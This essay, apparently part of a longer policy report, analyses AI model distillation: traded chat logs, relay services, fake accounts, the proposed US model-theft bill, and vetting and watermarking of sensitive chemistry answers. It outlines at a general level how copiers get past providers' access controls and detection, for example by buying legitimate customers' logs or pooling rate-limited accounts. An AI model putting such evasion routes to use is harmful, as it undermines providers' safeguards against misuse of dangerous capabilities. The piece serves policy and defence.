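A company that publishes an open model cannot control which better models later become available to teach it. It also matters whether researchers publish collections of model answers, businesses sell logs of their conversations with a chatbot, providers let anyone with an account get detailed scientific answers, and other developers release their own weights.

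### Published answers and traded logs

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A team that has such a collection can reuse it without going back to OpenAI.

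If researchers stopped publishing collections of model outputs, anyone who wanted to copy a model would have to query the provider directly. That would cost little more, but it would give the provider a chance to notice the copying. A ban could not recall existing collections, and a provider's terms of service may not bind someone who downloads answers that somebody else collected. Still, newer teacher models brought larger gains in the chemistry experiments, so old collections should lose some of their value as better models appear. It would make sense to leave detailed procedures in a few sensitive fields out of new datasets and publish the rest.

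Conversation logs are harder to control. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. The provider has no suspicious account to close, because the customers asked real questions for ordinary reasons. Most of these conversations are probably poor training material for a dangerous skill. But a buyer with a million of them could pick out the few thousand about chemistry, and no single customer would have shown an unusual interest in the subject.

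Some of the trade runs through "transfer stations", services that relay requests to American models and hide the requests' origin. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, describes them as a route to training data but cautions that a relay's presence does not prove that all its customers are distilling. Governments can act against relays that sell fraudulent access, but they would find it much harder to stop an honest business from selling its own old conversations.

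### The case for tighter access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect unauthorised distillation by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. This is sensible because a campaign spread over thousands of accounts and several providers can look small to each provider. The companies share less than they might because their lawyers worry about antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) recommends that the US authorities confirm that narrow security cooperation is legal, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014. Such cooperation would do little harm to honest customers, although a mistaken ban at one company could more easily spread to the others.

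The White House gives commercial and safety reasons for going further. In a memorandum of 23 April, its science adviser Michael Kratsios complained that distillers can offer products that seem to match American ones on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. According to ASIS International, he also wrote that distillation lets them "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models".

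Critics reply that distillation is ordinary practice. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the big companies distil their own models and that academics routinely distil commercial ones. Most people in the field accept academic distillation as long as the researchers are not building a competitor. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that nobody could enforce a ban on distillation, because any customer can turn answers into training data, and that the government should punish fraud instead.

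The two sides disagree less than the account above suggests. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) quotes even the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI as calling distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research". Nearly everyone agrees that using thousands of fake accounts is wrong, and they disagree mostly about how much else a rule should cover.

Tom's Hardware suspects that the security argument also serves the companies' profits, and notes that the companies have been accused of training on pirated books. Both points may be true, but neither shows that the danger is imaginary. A more useful test is whether a restriction addresses the danger its supporters cite. A company protecting its commercial lead needs to stop bulk collection of outputs in every subject. Preventing what happened in the chemistry experiments would mean controlling a few thousand answers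 in a narrow field, including answers to paying American customers who use their real names. Acting against fake accounts helps much more with the first aim than with the second. The two aims overlap in cybersecurity, because a student model may learn to attack software from ordinary programming answers.

The US government's own purchasing is also hard to reconcile with the safety argument. Maldonado (2026) notes in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that the Department of Defense wants models without usage policies that limit lawful military use. She considers training on lawfully licensed models quite different from fraudulent extraction, but wants Congress to write the distinction into law.

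### The case for open weights

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. The investor Bill Gurley has argued that treating open models as a danger to be licensed and contained goes against free-market principles. Fedasiuk, who cites both men, also describes software engineers who rely on Chinese models and fear losing them. This side has commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models.

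These are good arguments about competition, but they don't cover what happens when an open model has a dangerous ability. The better argument against restriction is that a substitute will soon appear. If an American developer keeps its weights private, users can download a Chinese model of similar ability a few months later. Withholding the best open model in the world could therefore delay access by some months, while withholding the fifth best would barely delay it.

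The US government also cannot restrict Chinese weights that people have already downloaded. It could make them legally risky for American businesses, and Just Security warns that sanctions would raise hard questions for firms that have built products on them. Those firms would probably comply, but a criminal with a copy would have no reason to.

### What independent researchers need

Measures against distillation are also likely to catch legitimate users, as Toner told the Senate. Safety researchers are especially likely to be caught because their work looks like distillation. An evaluator may send thousands of similar prompts about one dangerous skill, which is roughly the pattern providers look for.

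Some research also involves training a model on the answers. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with exceptions, and Anthropic's impose a similar restriction on anyone without permission, Khaleej Times reports. The small model that Wiliński and colleagues trained on GPT-5.1's answers probably doesn't compete with OpenAI's, but the provider writes the terms and can close the account. Kaunismaa and colleagues used Anthropic's models as teachers in their chemistry experiments, and several of them work at Anthropic. An outside group that wanted to repeat the experiments might depend on the company's goodwill to test its models.

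Hidden reasoning causes a similar problem, because Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to see the reasoning traces that providers hide from people who might copy their models. A company could show the traces only to selected researchers. Toner describes an arrangement of this kind, in which auditors would work in the company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. This would protect the traces fairly well, but other scientists could not check the auditors' data, and the company might choose sympathetic auditors.

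Toner also argues that companies should not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold test results or information about the goals they train models to pursue. If companies published those goals, researchers would have less need to infer them from models' answers, but they would still need outputs to find any differences between what a company intends and what its training rewards.

### Action in Washington

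The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April, is the most detailed proposal. It would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The government would publish a list of the attackers and consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The President could also freeze their property. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says Chinese companies can get around American controls on chip exports by distilling American models instead of training their own, and that the bill would close this loophole.

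The bill as introduced defines an extraction attack as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to train or improve another model. The attacker must also get round access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit such training. Officials may infer the purpose from signs such as how many queries someone sends and whether they concentrate on particular skills.

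Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, objects that federal sanctions should not depend on a private company's terms of service, which vary and change frequently. The bill is narrower than her criticism suggests, since only terms that specifically ban training count. But its definition of the "entities of concern" it applies to is broad, covering any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, wherever they live. A Canadian doctoral student who trained a model on a provider's answers in breach of its terms would qualify, although an American student would not. The Treasury seems very unlikely to pursue the Canadian, but the explicit exemptions Maldonado wants for academic research, open-source development and security testing would remove the doubt with little downside.

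The definition may also miss the trade in conversation logs. It covers querying that breaks the rules, but someone who buys logs from a legitimate customer has not queried the model.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced, though the unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version could find support. In the spring, Just Security named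 the annual defence bill as a possible way to pass the proposal. By 1 December, some members of Congress were trying to use the defence bill to tighten export controls on chips.

The executive branch has done less than its language implies. Kratsios's memorandum promises to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Lawfare called these commitments underwhelming. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for covert copying that amounted to theft of intellectual property. The September advisory gave providers recommendations but imposed no penalties.

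A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, dates from 22 October. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The proposal is modest, but an agreed definition would help because current estimates of copying depend on what each provider counts as copying.

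### Beijing and Brussels

PC Gamer reports that China's embassy called the April accusations "pure slander". Chinese officials were more accommodating in private. When American officials raised the subject at meetings in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft. It made no firm commitments, according to an American official interviewed by Reuters. In September, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to contain its AI industry.

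China also encourages distillation at home. In January, eight government agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports it as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, though Chinese government documents contain no instruction to copy American models. Khaleej Times reports that some Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. China's public position is right about the technique, but it does not address the charge that companies used fake accounts.

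The European Union's AI Act has no rule aimed specifically at distillation. The closest provision may be Article 53, which requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers data generated by other AI models. A company that sold a model in Europe and filled in the template honestly would therefore have to disclose some of what American investigators are trying to infer. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. It is unclear whether a model's harmless answers to ordinary customers would count as part of that risk.

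### Vetted access to scientific answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues propose giving vetted users access to sensitive scientific capabilities. Anthropic already does something similar in cybersecurity with Mythos 5. In chemistry, a university laboratory that passed a check might receive detailed procedures from the best model, while an unknown user would receive less.

A large company or a university department can easily prove what it does, but a self-taught student, a retired chemist, or a scientist in a country the provider does not serve may have no institution to vouch for them. Instead of refusing these users altogether, the provider could send unvetted users' questions in the most sensitive fields to an older model. They would still get a usable answer, and anyone trying to copy the newer model would get worse outputs to train on.

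Vetting does much less to stop someone who passes the check and then shares the answers. A collection like those in the chemistry experiments, about 5,000 answers of perhaps 8,000 characters each, would take up about 40 megabytes and fit on any memory stick. A vetted chemist could pass it on deliberately or have it stolen without noticing.

With a limit of 20 answers a day, one person would need 250 days to collect 5,000 answers, but ten people could do it in 25. The limit would also irritate many honest chemists. Smaller collections are probably less useful, but even a few dozen answers in a prompt helped Llama without any training. A limit loose enough to keep the service useful to chemists is unlikely to stop someone from collecting that many.

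Vetting gives the provider a name for each account, so the provider could plant a different hidden mark in each customer's answers, using something like Ma and colleagues' method, and test suspicious open models for all of the marks. But with a false-alarm rate of 2% per mark, checking 1,000 customers' marks would wrongly flag about 20 customers, so the test would have to become far more accurate before anyone relied on it. Vetting would mainly deter casual misuse and make large collections of answers riskier to assemble, but a government that can set up a convincing chemical company would still pass.

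### How much time restrictions could buy

Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, says every month of keeping American progress from China is a month to build safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models generally trail the leading models by only about four months, and UK AISI estimated in July that they trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

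SCSP gives figures from Epoch's capability index that allow a rough check. The best American model scored about 142 in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scored 163, a rise of 21 points in 17 months. Kimi K3 scored 158, five points lower, which is about four months of progress at that pace. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was about three points in January 2025 and nine that November, or roughly two months and seven months at the same pace. The gap therefore widened while, according to the US agencies, Chinese companies were distilling American models. SCSP read the older scores off a chart, and it warns that the index cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering.

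These lags already reflect copying, so they don't show how much time new restrictions would add. That depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from copying. If distillation supplies a quarter of their progress and restrictions block half of the distillation, the followers advance an eighth more slowly and the lag grows by about 1.5 months each year. If distillation supplies three-fifths, the same restrictions add about 3.6 months a year.

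Estimates of that share differ. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Toner thinks it is probably not the primary factor, and Fedasiuk expects that stopping it would slow Chinese progress but not end it. The smaller estimates seem more plausible, since Chinese companies have published their own engineering advances and nobody has produced public evidence that distillation contributed more.

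A few extra months could be valuable in cybersecurity. Defenders with early access to a strong model can find and fix software flaws before attackers get a similar model, provided that the software's owners install the fixes. The same months help less in chemistry and biology, because laboratories, hospitals and suppliers of dangerous materials usually take years to change how they work.
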